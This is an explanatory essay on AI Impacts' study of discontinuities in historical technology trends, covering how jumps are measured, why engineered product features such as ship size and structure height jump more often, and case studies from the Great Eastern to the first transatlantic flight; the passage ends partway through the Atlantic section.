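# Why engineered product features jump more often than other historical trends

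## What counts as a jump, and how were the trends sorted?

A technological trend is a measure of what people can make or do, tracked over time, such as the height of the tallest building, the fastest crossing of the Atlantic, or the number of books a continent produces in a century. Each new point usually falls roughly where one would expect from the earlier points. Sometimes an advance arrives decades or centuries early, which researchers call a discontinuity, or jump. Jumps seem to be more common in engineered features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other historical trends, and there are several competing explanations.

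The pattern comes from an investigation by AI Impacts, a project run by the researcher Katja Grace that collects evidence on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence. The investigation's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation*, first appeared in February 2015 and was last substantially updated in April 2020. Grace wrote it with Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

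### Why an AI project studied ships and cotton gins

AI Impacts wants to answer large questions, such as whether AI will pass human abilities gradually or all at once. Grace finds these hard to answer directly. She told Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that the project breaks them into smaller questions until it reaches some it can answer. One such question is whether fairly good cotton gins (machines that take the seeds out of cotton) existed just before Eli Whitney's famous one of 1793.

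The claim behind the project was that one discovery could take the world from fairly modest AI systems to drastically more capable ones. Grace checked this by asking whether other technologies see huge jumps, and then whether AI differs from them in some way that would make it more prone to jumps. She distinguished this from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement in a feedback loop. A jump requires only one advance that lands far ahead of the trend, with or without a feedback loop.

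Whether AI progress will jump affects what people should prepare for. A jump on the way to human-level AI would make it more likely that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, or that a single decision to deploy a system has enormous consequences, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Researchers can estimate when AI will reach human level by extending today's trends if progress is smooth. Such estimates are much less useful if a jump is likely, and it then makes more sense to study how to prepare for one or get some warning.

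The frequency of jumps in past technologies was meant to give a starting estimate of how likely a jump in AI progress is, which evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower. Sorting the trends into categories was meant to show whether jumps are more common in certain kinds of trend. If they are, one could ask whether AI progress is of that kind.

In August 2015 the project began paying outsiders for examples (Grace 2015, *Introducing research bounties*). AI Impacts (2015) offered about $50 to $500 for a good example, which had to take the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B". Whether Whitney's cotton gin was a jump, for instance, depends on the metric chosen. A new gin might change the weight of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, the number of workers injured, or the number of gins in use, and it could be far ahead of the trend on one of these and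 ordinary on another.

In the early years, the methods varied from person to person. The bounty, for example, was also open to cases that merely seemed abrupt. In 2019 the team tried to make the case studies consistent and arrived at the rules below.

### Extrapolating a trend

To say that something came early, we need to know when it was expected. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers worked this out. At each data point, they used the earlier points to decide what the trend had been so far. They nearly always chose between a linear trend, which adds the same amount every year, and an exponential trend, which grows by the same percentage every year. They looked for other curves only when a trend was very clearly something else. They treated a series that did not bend upward as linear, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

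They made this judgement afresh at each point, although it changed only occasionally within a series. They repeated it because a sensible guess about a trend changes as the data come in. After a few slow years, growth that looked steep may look like noise around a gentler slope. The trend also didn't have to start at the first data point. If a measure was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed, the researchers might judge a new point in 1992 only against the climb since 1967. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, for example, treats the record tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship as linear up to 1804 and exponential afterwards.

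The researchers usually left the expected rate unchanged after a single jump. After two jumps in a row, they generally accepted that a faster period had begun and started a new trend at the third point. A burst of rapid progress can therefore count as one or two jumps and then stop counting, even though the pace has not slowed.

After choosing the shape and the starting point, the researchers calculated the average rate between the first and last points of that stretch. They did not fit a line through all the points, which a statistician would probably try first. Their method relies heavily on two data points, and an error in either makes the rate wrong. AI Impacts argues that because the researchers had already picked a stretch that the chosen shape fitted reasonably well, the average between its ends should be a fair estimate of the expected yearly progress.

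### The size of a jump

The unit is years of progress: how long the old trend would have taken to deliver the same gain, minus the time that passed. For a linear trend,

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain − years elapsed

where "years elapsed" runs from the last data point to the new one. AI Impacts' own example has a trend that rises by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate would have needed 100 years. It took 5. So the new development is a jump of 95 years.

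An exponential trend multiplies, so the same calculation runs in logarithms:

size of jump = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ growth rate − years elapsed

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is the average yearly increase in the logarithm of the measure. The first term is again the number of years the old trend would have needed.

Whether a trend is treated as linear or exponential can greatly change the size of a jump, even when the data are the same. Suppose the measure in the example had risen from 400 to 600 units over the century before the last data point. A straight line through those points rises 2 units a year, and the jump is 95 years as before. An exponential curve grows at ln(600 ÷ 400) ÷ 100, or about 0.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the step from 600 to 800 would take ln(800 ÷ 600) ÷ 0.00405, or about 71 years, so the jump shrinks to 66 years.

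The formula subtracts the elapsed time, so it counts only progress ahead of the old trend. If a measure stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the expected progress in one step, the formula gives zero. The change would have looked sudden to people at the time, but it only returned the measure to where the old trend would have put it.

A jump of many years can be a modest increase in value. In the example, the new value is only a third higher than the old one, but the jump is 95 years long because the trend behind it was slow. This matters when comparing trends of different speeds.

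AI Impacts excluded data points with fewer than two predecessors from its count of possible jumps, because they have no trend to depart from. It also excluded points where it suspected that earlier records were missing and points whose value was too ambiguous, though it might still use these to establish the trend for later points. It excluded the first appearance of anything as well. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. Since the previous rate of progress was zero, this increase represents infinitely many years of progress. Every measure that starts at zero does this once, so AI Impacts treats it as a separate matter.

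When a source gave a range, the researchers used the value they were confident had been reached. For example, if the best value in 1909 was between 10 and 12, they entered 10. If they knew only that some progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, they recorded it under 2015. Incomplete records can therefore make several small advances look like one step, and this problem affects some kinds of trend more than others.

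### Moderate, large and robust

An advance counts as a jump if it represents at least 10 years of progress. Jumps of at least 100 years are large, and smaller ones are moderate. These cut-offs are for convenience and don't mark natural boundaries.

The formula gives a number for any series, even one with poor data. If a trend consists of four scattered points, the fifth will quite likely miss any line drawn through them, possibly by centuries. AI Impacts therefore added a second test. A jump is robust if the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, so that it lies outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data. A moderate jump can pass this test, and even a very large one fails if there is too little data before it.

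A researcher judged each jump individually, without a formula, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the results as "according to my judgment". Her rule of thumb was that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger a jump must be to stand out from it. That principle seems right to me, but another careful person could sort the borderline cases differently. Grace expected many small errors in the data. She would not have been surprised if closer work changed her list of large robust events by one or two, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

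A single event can cause jumps in several trends, and researchers can always define more trends. The investigation treats the tallest structure ever built, the tallest freestanding structure and the tallest building as separate trends, so one tower can cause a jump in all three. Grace therefore considers the number of events more interesting than the number of jumps, and treats the number of jumps as informative mainly relative to the number of trends examined.

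### Two ways of sorting a trend

AI Impacts gave every trend two labels, one for what sort of thing it measures and one for how close that measure comes to the purpose of the activity.

| Label | Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sort of thing | Technical | A basic physical quantity | Intensity of artificial light |
| | Product | A usable good or service | Height of the tallest structure |
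| | Industry | An entire industry | Total production of books |
| | Societal | Society at large | Deaths from syphilis |
| How close to the point | Feature | A desirable property that is not the main purpose | Size of a ship |
| | Performance proxy | Something close to the purpose | Cotton ginned per person per day |
| | Value proxy | Net worth, once costs are counted | Cost-effectiveness of explosives |

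The two labels combine. Ship size is a product feature, because a ship is an object for use and its size is desirable but isn't the ship's purpose. Light intensity is a technical feature. Cotton ginned per person per day is a product performance proxy, because a gin's purpose is more or less to clean cotton with little labour.

"Technical" is the label most likely to mislead, because it suggests engineering. AI Impacts uses it for basic physical quantities, and Grace describes it as having to do with scientific results, such as the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance). Trends in the engineering of ships, towers and guns, such as ship tonnage, count as product trends, so reading "technical trends" as "engineering trends" reverses the comparison.

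Something can count as a "feature" even if people wanted it. Navies in the age of sail wanted large ships because they were harder to sink and carried more guns. But their goal was to win battles, so they also had to consider cost, seaworthiness, and how many ships they could afford.

The categories are not sharply separated. Grace counts the firing rate of guns as a product feature, but one could argue that firing quickly is close to a gun's main purpose. AI Impacts defines each category in a line and gives no test for such cases, so the labels, like the robustness judgements, depend on someone's judgement, in this case about what an activity is for.

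### Records and totals

Another difference between the trends cuts across both labels. Many of them are record trends, in which each point is the best single value that anyone has reached so far. For ship size, the researchers took a list of Royal Navy warships and kept only those that were larger than every ship before them. All the ordinary ships drop out. A record of this kind can never fall, and one builder with one ship can move it as far as he is able to build. (One of the height trends is a partial exception. It follows the tallest freestanding structure still standing, so it falls when the holder collapses.)

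Other trends are totals that combine the work of many scribes and printers, or the outcomes of many patients. Examples are the number of books Western Europe produced in a century and the number of syphilis deaths in a year. These totals can fall as well as rise, and one extraordinary book or one remarkable cure barely changes them.

Suppose a ship of 20,000 tons joins a fleet of 1,000 ships of 2,000 tons each. The record for ship size rises tenfold, while the fleet's total tonnage rises by one per cent. The new ship is therefore an enormous jump in the trend for record ship size, but may well be too small to notice in the trend for total tonnage.

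Not all record trends are product features. The warmest superconductor and the brightest artificial light are also records, and both are technical. The books and the syphilis deaths belong to the industry and societal categories. Comparing product features with all the other trends together therefore means comparing them with a mixture of records that a single laboratory could break and totals that no single person could have moved very far.

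## How much more often do product features jump?

Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend among product features and 0.7 among all the other trends. Both averages come from a table in which AI Impacts sorted its trends into three main categories and pooled the remaining eight trends from several smaller ones. The table below reproduces the published counts and adds totals in the last two rows.

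| Category | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Trends with any jump | Large jumps | Large jumps per trend | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 (81%) | 32 | 2.0 | 11 (69%) |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 (50%) | 3 | 0.4 | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 (33%) | 0 | 0.0 | 0 (0%) |
| Remaining categories | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 (13%) | 4 | 0.5 | 1 (13%) |
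| All except product features | 22 | 15 | 0.7 | 7 (32%) | 7 | 0.3 | 4 (18%) |
| All trends | 38 | 88 | 2.3 | 20 (53%) | 39 | 1.0 | 15 (39%) |

(Grace gives the number of trends as 37 early in her article and 38 later on. The table adds up to 38.)

Of the product features, 81 per cent had at least one jump, against 32 per cent of the other trends. The 13 product features that jumped also did so more often, averaging 5.6 jumps each, while the seven other trends that jumped averaged 2.1. Product features lead by a factor of roughly 2.6 on each measure, which together gives them about 6.7 times as many jumps per trend.

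The median product feature had between five and six jumps, while the median for the other trends was zero, so the high average isn't due to a single outlier. It isn't due to small jumps either, since the ratio for large jumps alone is about 6.

### Products or features?

The gap could come from trends being about products, from their being about features, or from the combination. Technical features had 1.0 jumps per trend and product performance proxies had 0.3, compared with 4.6 for product features. So neither being about a product nor being about a feature seems to go with many jumps on its own.

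Grace also compared all product trends with all technical ones. Product trends had around four times as many jumps, but were less than twice as likely to have any. Most of the difference is therefore in how many jumps a trend has, if it has any.

The contrast with performance proxies is the less reliable of the two, because it rests on six trends and some debatable labels. One of the two jumps among the performance proxies is Whitney's cotton gin. The other must be the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that broke the airspeed record in 1956, because no other assignment matches the table's totals. AI Impacts therefore treats the record speed of aircraft as a performance proxy, but the record speed of crossing the Atlantic as a feature.

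This is reasonable for a liner, which also has to be safe, comfortable and affordable. But speed is surely close to the main purpose of a telegraph cable, and arguably of an aeroplane built to cross an ocean. If we relabel the three Atlantic trends (for passengers, messages and military payloads) as performance proxies, product features have 57 jumps in 13 trends, or 4.4 per trend, which is hardly a change. Performance proxies go from 0.3 to 2.0 jumps per trend and overtake technical features. The gap between product features and technical features doesn't depend on this choice, so it deserves more confidence.

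### A significance test, and why it overstates the evidence

Could the difference between 13 of 16 and 7 of 22 be luck? The usual tool for such small numbers is Fisher's exact test. Imagine writing each of the 38 trends on a card, marking the 20 that had a jump, and dealing 16 cards at random into a pile called "product features". On average the pile would contain 8.4 marked cards. The test gives the probability that it contains 13 or more:

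p = sum over k = 13 to 16 of C(16, k) × C(22, 20 − k) ÷ C(38, 20) ≈ 0.003

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things out of n. A random deal would produce a split this lopsided about three times in a thousand. The same calculation for large jumps, which 11 of 16 product features and 4 of 22 other trends had, gives about 0.002.

These numbers are less impressive than they would be if the cards were independent. The clearest example of overlap is AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, which has four trends that overlap heavily. One tracks the tallest structure ever built, and another tracks the tallest freestanding structure, which excludes only masts held up by guy wires. Such masts were the tallest structures only between 1954 and 2008, so the two trends are identical for thousands of years before that. Each has six jumps, five of which are the same buildings at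 the same dates.

Together, these two trends are only slightly more evidence that product features jump than one of them alone, but the test counts them as separate pieces of evidence. Including more height trends of this kind would have lowered the p-value further.

A second problem is that Fisher's test assumes someone chose the comparison before seeing the results. Grace presents the product-feature pattern as one of several observations about where jumps turned up in the finished data. Another is that they turn up when the Victorian engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel is involved. Anyone who divides 38 trends in enough ways will find some divisions that split the jumps unevenly, and the p-value doesn't account for the divisions that showed nothing.

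### Most of the jumps come from three subjects

The case studies show where the 73 jumps came from. The last column of the table counts the distinct events behind them.

| Subject | Trends | Jumps | Large jumps | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure height | 4 | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| Ship size | 4 | 21 | 2 | 14 |
| Crossing the Atlantic | 3 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Altitude | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Bridge span | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
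| Product features without jumps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 73 | 32 | 48 |

Structure height and ship size together account for 46 of the 73 jumps, or 63 per cent. Adding the Atlantic crossings brings the share to 85 per cent.

Some of these counts vary between sources. For the Royal Navy's largest warships, AI Impacts and Grace both report eleven jumps in tonnage, but AI Impacts reports six in displacement (the weight of the ship) and Grace reports eight, the number needed to reach the published total of 73. The other two ship jumps belong to the SS Great Eastern, a giant passenger ship of 1858. AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the Great Eastern with the naval ships, once by tonnage and once by displacement, and counted each comparison as a trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* reports eight jumps, four of them large,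 but the total of 73 is consistent with only five, three of them large.

The number of jumps in ship size also depends heavily on the choice of curve. All 19 naval jumps are moderate, and they appear only if one expects linear or exponential growth. AI Impacts found that neither naval series jumps by more than ten years when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up towards infinity at a finite date. Removing those 19 jumps lowers the average number of jumps per product-feature trend from 4.6 to 3.4.

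Leaving out ships and structures altogether again gives an average of 3.4 jumps per trend, with 27 jumps in eight trends. Leaving out the Atlantic trends as well lowers the average to 2.2, with 11 jumps in five trends. That is still three times the average for trends that aren't about product features. But only two of the five remaining trends (40 per cent) have any jumps, which is not much more than the 32 per cent among trends that aren't about product features.

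The events column shows another kind of double counting. The Empire State Building accounts for four jumps, one in each height trend. Columbus's second voyage accounts for three, because the same ships would have set the record for passengers, messages and weapons. The 15 jumps outside product features come from 15 separate events. Counting events instead of jumps gives 48 for product features and 15 for other trends, or 3.0 and 0.7 per trend. This lowers the ratio from almost 7 to a little over 4.

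### Comparing subjects instead of trends

A fairer test counts each subject once, however many trends the researchers drew from it. Nine of AI Impacts' 21 case studies are mainly about product features, if we include telecommunications: ship size, structure height, bridge span, altitude, the firing rate of guns, telecommunications, and the three kinds of Atlantic crossing. The other twelve include superconductors, explosives, cotton gins, book production and chess programs.

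| What the subject had | Product features | Other subjects | Fisher's test (one-sided p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one jump of any kind | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0.32 |
| At least one large robust jump | 7 of 9 (78%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0.008 |

Most of the difference disappears when the comparison is only whether a subject jumps at all. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time. Moving telecommunications to the other group changes the counts to 7 of 8 against 7 of 13, with a p-value of 0.13, which is still weak evidence of a difference.

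The difference in how often trends jump holds up much better. If we average the jumps per trend within each subject, and then across subjects, product features average 4.3 jumps per trend and the other subjects average 0.9. So the over-representation of towers and ships explains little of that gap.

The result in the bottom row of the table also holds up, though the three Atlantic subjects are hardly independent. For example, the first non-stop Atlantic flight is a large robust jump for both passengers and military payloads. If we count the three as one subject, the comparison becomes 5 of 7 against 2 of 12, and p rises to about 0.03. That seems to me about as much evidence as we could expect from 21 loosely chosen subjects.

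The ratio would still be about 5 if one included the jumps that AI Impacts left out. Record speeds on land contain no jumps if one treats all the records as a single linear trend, but four moderate ones if one splits them into several trends. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but AI Impacts left them out because it suspected that its data were missing earlier machines. Adding these six jumps would raise the average outside product features from 0.7 to about 1.0, while using all eight bridge jumps would raise the average for product features to 4.8.

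### The ten large robust events

Most of the 88 jumps are departures from trends that were unclear to begin with, and only 20 are robust. The robust share is similar for product features (17 of 73 jumps, or 23 per cent) and other trends (3 of 15, or 20 per cent), so counting only robust jumps leaves the relative gap in how often they jump about the same. If product features jumped more often merely because their data were messier, we might expect a smaller share of their jumps to be robust.

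The strictest list is Grace's ten events that caused a large robust jump in at least one trend. Eight of them belong to product features:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC (structure height)
- the Great Eastern, 1858 (ship size)
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 (message speed)
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 (message speed)
- the Paris Gun, a long-range German gun, 1918 (altitude)
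- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (passenger and payload speed)
- the George Washington Bridge, 1931 (bridge span)
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which Grace's list dates to 1958 (payload speed)

The remaining two belong to technical features: the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, and YBa2Cu3O7, a material that broke the temperature record for superconductors in 1987. AI Impacts must have classed the nuclear case as technical, because the published table has no large jumps among product performance proxies. It might look like a performance proxy, since the measure is how much TNT would do the same job as a given weight of explosive.

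Product features account for eight of the ten events. They make up 42 per cent of the trends, so an even spread would have given them about four. They average 0.5 events per trend, compared with 0.09 for the other trends. Four of Grace's five moderate robust events are also in product features, and the fifth is the Fairey Delta 2.

The size of the difference depends on which other trends we compare with product features. The eight trends in technical features had two events, or 0.25 per trend, which is half the rate for product features. With numbers this small, one more physics discovery would have closed much of the gap. The contrast is larger with the 14 trends that are not features of any kind, which had no large robust events.

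Even that contrast depends on how we classify four of the ten events, which are faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic (the two cables, the flight and the missile). If we relabel their trends as performance proxies, as before, product features have four events left in 13 trends (0.31 per trend) and performance proxies have four in nine (0.44 per trend). Product features then have only slightly more large robust events per trend than the other trends, at 0.31 against 0.24. They still have more jumps of all sizes, at 4.4 per trend against 1.2.

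## Which product features jumped, and why?

The jumps in product features have several causes. AI Impacts looked into them only briefly, and in several cases Grace has little idea why a jump happened.

### Ship size and the Great Eastern

The largest warship in the Royal Navy measured 1,522 tons in 1637, 2,530 tons in 1804 and 3,853 tons in 1855. These tons are in "builder's old measurement", an English estimate of cargo capacity that uses only a ship's length and width in feet:

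tonnage = (length − 3/5 × width) × width × (width ÷ 2) ÷ 94

This measure of ship size uses half the width in place of the depth, so it can mislead when ship designs change. AI Impacts used it because few people recorded displacement until late in the period. The displacement figures AI Impacts found for the 1850s also show the large step at the end of that decade.

Several of the naval jumps have no obvious cause. The Ville de Paris (1795), the Hibernia (1804) and the Queen (1839) don't seem to have used any dramatically new technology. The Duke of Wellington (1852) was the navy's first steam-powered ship of the line, and shipwrights cut its unfinished hull apart and lengthened it by 30 feet, apparently to fit the engines.

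The largest naval jump, of 77 years in tonnage and 59 in displacement, came in 1860 with the iron-hulled Warrior. Wooden ships had been close to the maximum size that wood allowed. The Mersey and the Orlando, wooden frigates about 335 feet long, suffered badly from the strain of their own length, and the navy scrapped the Orlando in 1871 and the Mersey soon after. Iron removed that limit, so the next ship could be much bigger.

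The Great Eastern, which Brunel designed with the shipbuilder John Scott Russell, was far larger still. It could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. It was 692 feet long, measured 22,990 tons and displaced 32,160 tons. Grace puts its weight at about five times that of any earlier ship. Warships are probably a fair comparison, because the largest ship in the world in 1855, the liner Persia, was only about 4 per cent larger than the largest warship.

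How many years ahead of the trend the Great Eastern was depends on which curve one draws through the naval records. In the table below, the figures of 416 and 11 years come from AI Impacts, and the other rows apply the same calculation to other curves.

| Curve through the naval records up to 1855 | Size of the Great Eastern's jump |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1637 | about 1,790 years |
| Exponential from 1637 | 416 years |
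| Exponential from 1804 | about 214 years |
| Hyperbola, with 1 ÷ tonnage falling steadily | about 115 years |
| Hyperbola, with 1 ÷ tonnage³ falling steadily | 11 years |

Between 1637 and 1855, the naval record grew by an average of 0.43 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have taken 419 years to grow from 3,853 to 22,990 tons. The Great Eastern reached 22,990 tons after three years, 416 years ahead of the exponential trend.

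The last row works differently. AI Impacts noticed that 1 divided by the cube of the record tonnage falls in a nearly straight line over time. On a scale where the 1637 value is 100, it had fallen to 6.2 by 1855, or about 0.43 a year. At that rate it would reach zero, which means an infinitely large ship, in about 1869. The Great Eastern's value was 0.03, which the line would also have reached in about 1869. The ship came in 1858, 11 years early.

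Even an infinitely large ship in 1858 would have been only 11 years early, so the Great Eastern's figure of 11 years doesn't mean it was nearly ordinary. Using displacement instead of tonnage gives 13 years. The hyperbola fits the naval records better than an exponential, but it must have failed soon after 1869. AI Impacts doesn't know why ship sizes followed such a curve.

The Great Eastern was a commercial disaster. Its intended route to the Far East never had enough traffic, so its owners ran it across the Atlantic, where it couldn't compete with faster ships. Its cargo holds never filled. Its first American venture brought in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000. Overheads were $72,000, and the company was paying $5,000 a day in interest. When a rock tore a gash 83 feet long in its outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair. The owners sold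 it in 1864 after years of losses, and it then laid telegraph cables for a decade.

Nobody else wanted a ship as large as the Great Eastern for a long time. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the City of Paris of 1889 at 10,499 gross tons (a measure of internal volume), a little over half the Great Eastern's 18,915. No ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length until 1899, or its gross tonnage until 1901.

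Nuño Sempere made an independent check in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, using the lengths of passenger ships. He found that the Great Eastern, at 211 metres, was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and he put the jump at about 40 years, roughly a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. Measuring length instead of weight doesn't explain the difference if ships keep their proportions and the trend is exponential. A ship 1.8 times as long, wide and deep as another weighs almost six times as much, but the usual growth in weight is also faster than the growth in length by the same factor (in logarithms), so both measures give the same number of years.

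The two figures differ mainly because Sempere counted the years until a longer ship was built, whereas AI Impacts calculated how long the old trend would have taken to reach the ship's size. Ship sizes grew much faster in the late nineteenth century than in the two centuries before, so the real wait was much shorter than the extrapolated one. Both figures suggest that the ship was well ahead of its time. Sempere takes the ship as a proof of concept that one person who explores, or simply ignores economic incentives, can cause a sizeable jump.

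### Structure heights

The jumps in structure height include the longest in the investigation, mainly because height records had been rising so slowly before them. In the data Grace used, the record rose from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of about 9,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

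Grace has doubts about the 13-metre record, which belongs to the Anu Ziggurat in Mesopotamia, a flat platform that seems to have carried a temple of about the same height. Even if the platform and temple together stood 26 metres high, the old trend would have taken about 3,700 years to go from that height to 62.5 metres. The exact number of years means little, but the pyramid would probably still be a jump under any plausible figure for the earlier record.

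The Djoser pyramid, a royal tomb, was the first of five record pyramids that raised the record height to 146.5 metres in about a hundred years. Grace therefore sees the jump as the start of faster growth. Growth then stopped for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral passed the tallest pyramid in 1311. A burst followed by such a long pause suggests that the jump came largely from a change in how much rulers would spend on their tombs, though the new use of stone on a huge scale must also have mattered.

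The 300-metre Eiffel Tower of 1889 is a jump of about 10,000 years when compared with the tallest structures ever built, or of 54 years when compared with the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time. The all-time record had risen by only 23 metres between the tallest pyramid and the 169-metre Washington Monument of 1884. The record for structures still standing had fallen over the centuries as spires burned or collapsed, and it was climbing again in the 1870s, so the tower was less far ahead of it.

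Grace judged only the 54-year jump to be robust, probably because the Washington Monument had itself been a 106-year jump in the record of tallest structures ever, so it was unclear how that trend should continue after 1884.

A record that can fall also produces some odd jumps. St Nikolai in Hamburg (1874) counts as a jump of 224 years and Rouen Cathedral (1876) as one of 307, although both were shorter than Lincoln Cathedral had been in 1311. They exceeded a low recent trend, but they don't show that builders had learned to build higher than before.

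The Eiffel Tower did involve a different way of building. Daily Passport, a travel site, credits the tower's height to its wrought-iron lattice and describes the tower as the main entrance to the 1889 world's fair. The Washington Monument, finished five years earlier, is still the tallest masonry structure in the world. Iron therefore let engineers build much higher than anyone has built in stone, much as it let them build longer ships. But the fair also explains why anyone wanted a tower that tall, since a railway station or an office would have had little use for the height.

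The Burj Khalifa in Dubai is a recent structure whose jump in height depends heavily on what it is compared with. Its height of about 829 metres is a jump of 90 years among buildings, 35 years among freestanding structures standing at the time, and 32 years among all freestanding structures ever. Among structures of any kind, the jump is less than ten years, because guyed television and radio masts had already passed 600 metres in the 1960s.

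Grace counts only one of these jumps, the one in building height, as robust. The record height for buildings rose by about three metres a year from 1909 to 2004, when Taipei 101 reached 509 metres. Within six years, the Burj Khalifa added 319 metres, about a century's growth at that rate. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), it took five years to build and cost $1.5 billion. Masts had reached such heights long before, so the jump probably owes a good deal to a developer's willingness to pay for a habitable structure that tall.

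### A bridge and a gun

The George Washington Bridge opened between New York and New Jersey in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 132 years. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* describes the span as virtually double that of its largest predecessor.

The record for bridge spans follows neither a straight line nor an exponential, so the size of its jumps depends heavily on where one starts the trend. In a few trials with different straight lines, five bridges were always jumps, including the George Washington Bridge. AI Impacts chose span over total length partly because it is easier to use extra money to add spans to a bridge than to lengthen each one. A record span should therefore reflect engineering more than budget.

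This case involved a new engineering idea. Engineers usually stiffened the deck of a long suspension bridge with deep trusses to keep it from moving under wind and traffic. The chief engineer, Othmar Ammann, relied on deflection theory, according to which a long deck needs less stiffening in proportion to its length because its own weight resists movement. His bridge's span was about 350 times as long as its deck was thick, compared with about 60 times for typical long suspension bridges of the time. According to ASCE, the more flexible design saved nearly $10 million.

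Demand was also unusually high. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes a public outcry for roads and bridges as suburbs and car ownership grew, and the new Port of New York Authority's efforts to meet it. This kind of saving matters most where a very long bridge is already almost worth building.

The Paris Gun had no comparable new theory behind it, as far as Grace could tell. Its shells reached a height of 42.3 kilometres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) reports this as a jump of 227 years. Grace describes the previous record as around one mile, but AI Impacts' table of records includes a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803, so the real increase in height was closer to sixfold. AI Impacts may also have missed some guns between 1893 and 1918, which would break the jump into smaller steps.

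The gun was built for range, and Guinness World Records' *Longest range of a gun* lists the distance it achieved as 122 kilometres. If we ignore air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees rises to a quarter of its range, and one fired more steeply rises higher. A gun that can hit a city from that far away therefore breaks the altitude record, even if its designers weren't trying to.

The gun was also a poor weapon. Each shell weighed 120 kilograms but carried only 7 kilograms of explosive, according to *Paris Gun*, an entry in the Encyclopedia Astronautica. Three guns fired 351 shells and killed 256 people. The barrels wore out quickly, and the guns were only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building until the German army wanted to damage morale in Paris. If so, the altitude trend partly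 reflects changes in what people wanted to shoot at.

The altitude record looks much smoother when the object has to be a person. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) found only one jump of more than ten years since 1800, a 23-year jump from Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. The record for any object also counts shells and the tiny metal pellets that an experiment fired into orbit around the Sun in 1957. Anyone with an unusual reason to send something upward can break that record without having to bring a passenger back alive.

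### Crossing the Atlantic

The first jump in all three Atlantic trends came in 1493, when Columbus crossed faster on his second voyage than on his first. AI Impacts counts this as 1,465 years of progress. Its *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* attributes the faster crossing to chance, the crew's experience, and their knowing this time where they were going, none of which is a change in technology. Several of the later jumps share a common mechanism.

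Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable then carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the message. The cable sent about six words an hour. At that rate, a 140-character message of some 25 words takes about four hours, which is roughly fifty times as fast as a ship that needs nine days and amounts to a jump of two thousand years. A message of 1,000 words takes nearly seven days, only slightly less than the ship. Beyond about 1,400 words the ship is faster, assuming that someone has already written the message down.

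The 1858 cable failed after a few weeks. A second working cable, in 1866, was a further jump of 1,335 years. According to *Dot dot dash*, a page by the software company AVEVA, it carried eight words a minute, which is almost eighty times the rate of the first. Telegraphs had already worked on land before 1858, but their speed didn't count in the Atlantic record until a cable reached the other side. In 1865, a cable snapped after the crew had paid out 1,062 miles of it. It couldn't carry messages across the ocean, so that year's work doesn't appear in the record.

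AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) used a measure that gives credit for shorter distances. It multiplied the amount of information a technology can carry per second by the distance it can carry it, and found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. A later note on the page warns of uncorrected errors but says the overall conclusion is likely to hold. The comparison is loose because this doesn't measure how long a short message takes, but the result fits the idea that requiring a full crossing helped create the jump.

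The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the clearest case. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Then, in June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed of 106 knots was about four times the record for ocean liners, and counts as a jump of 351 years.

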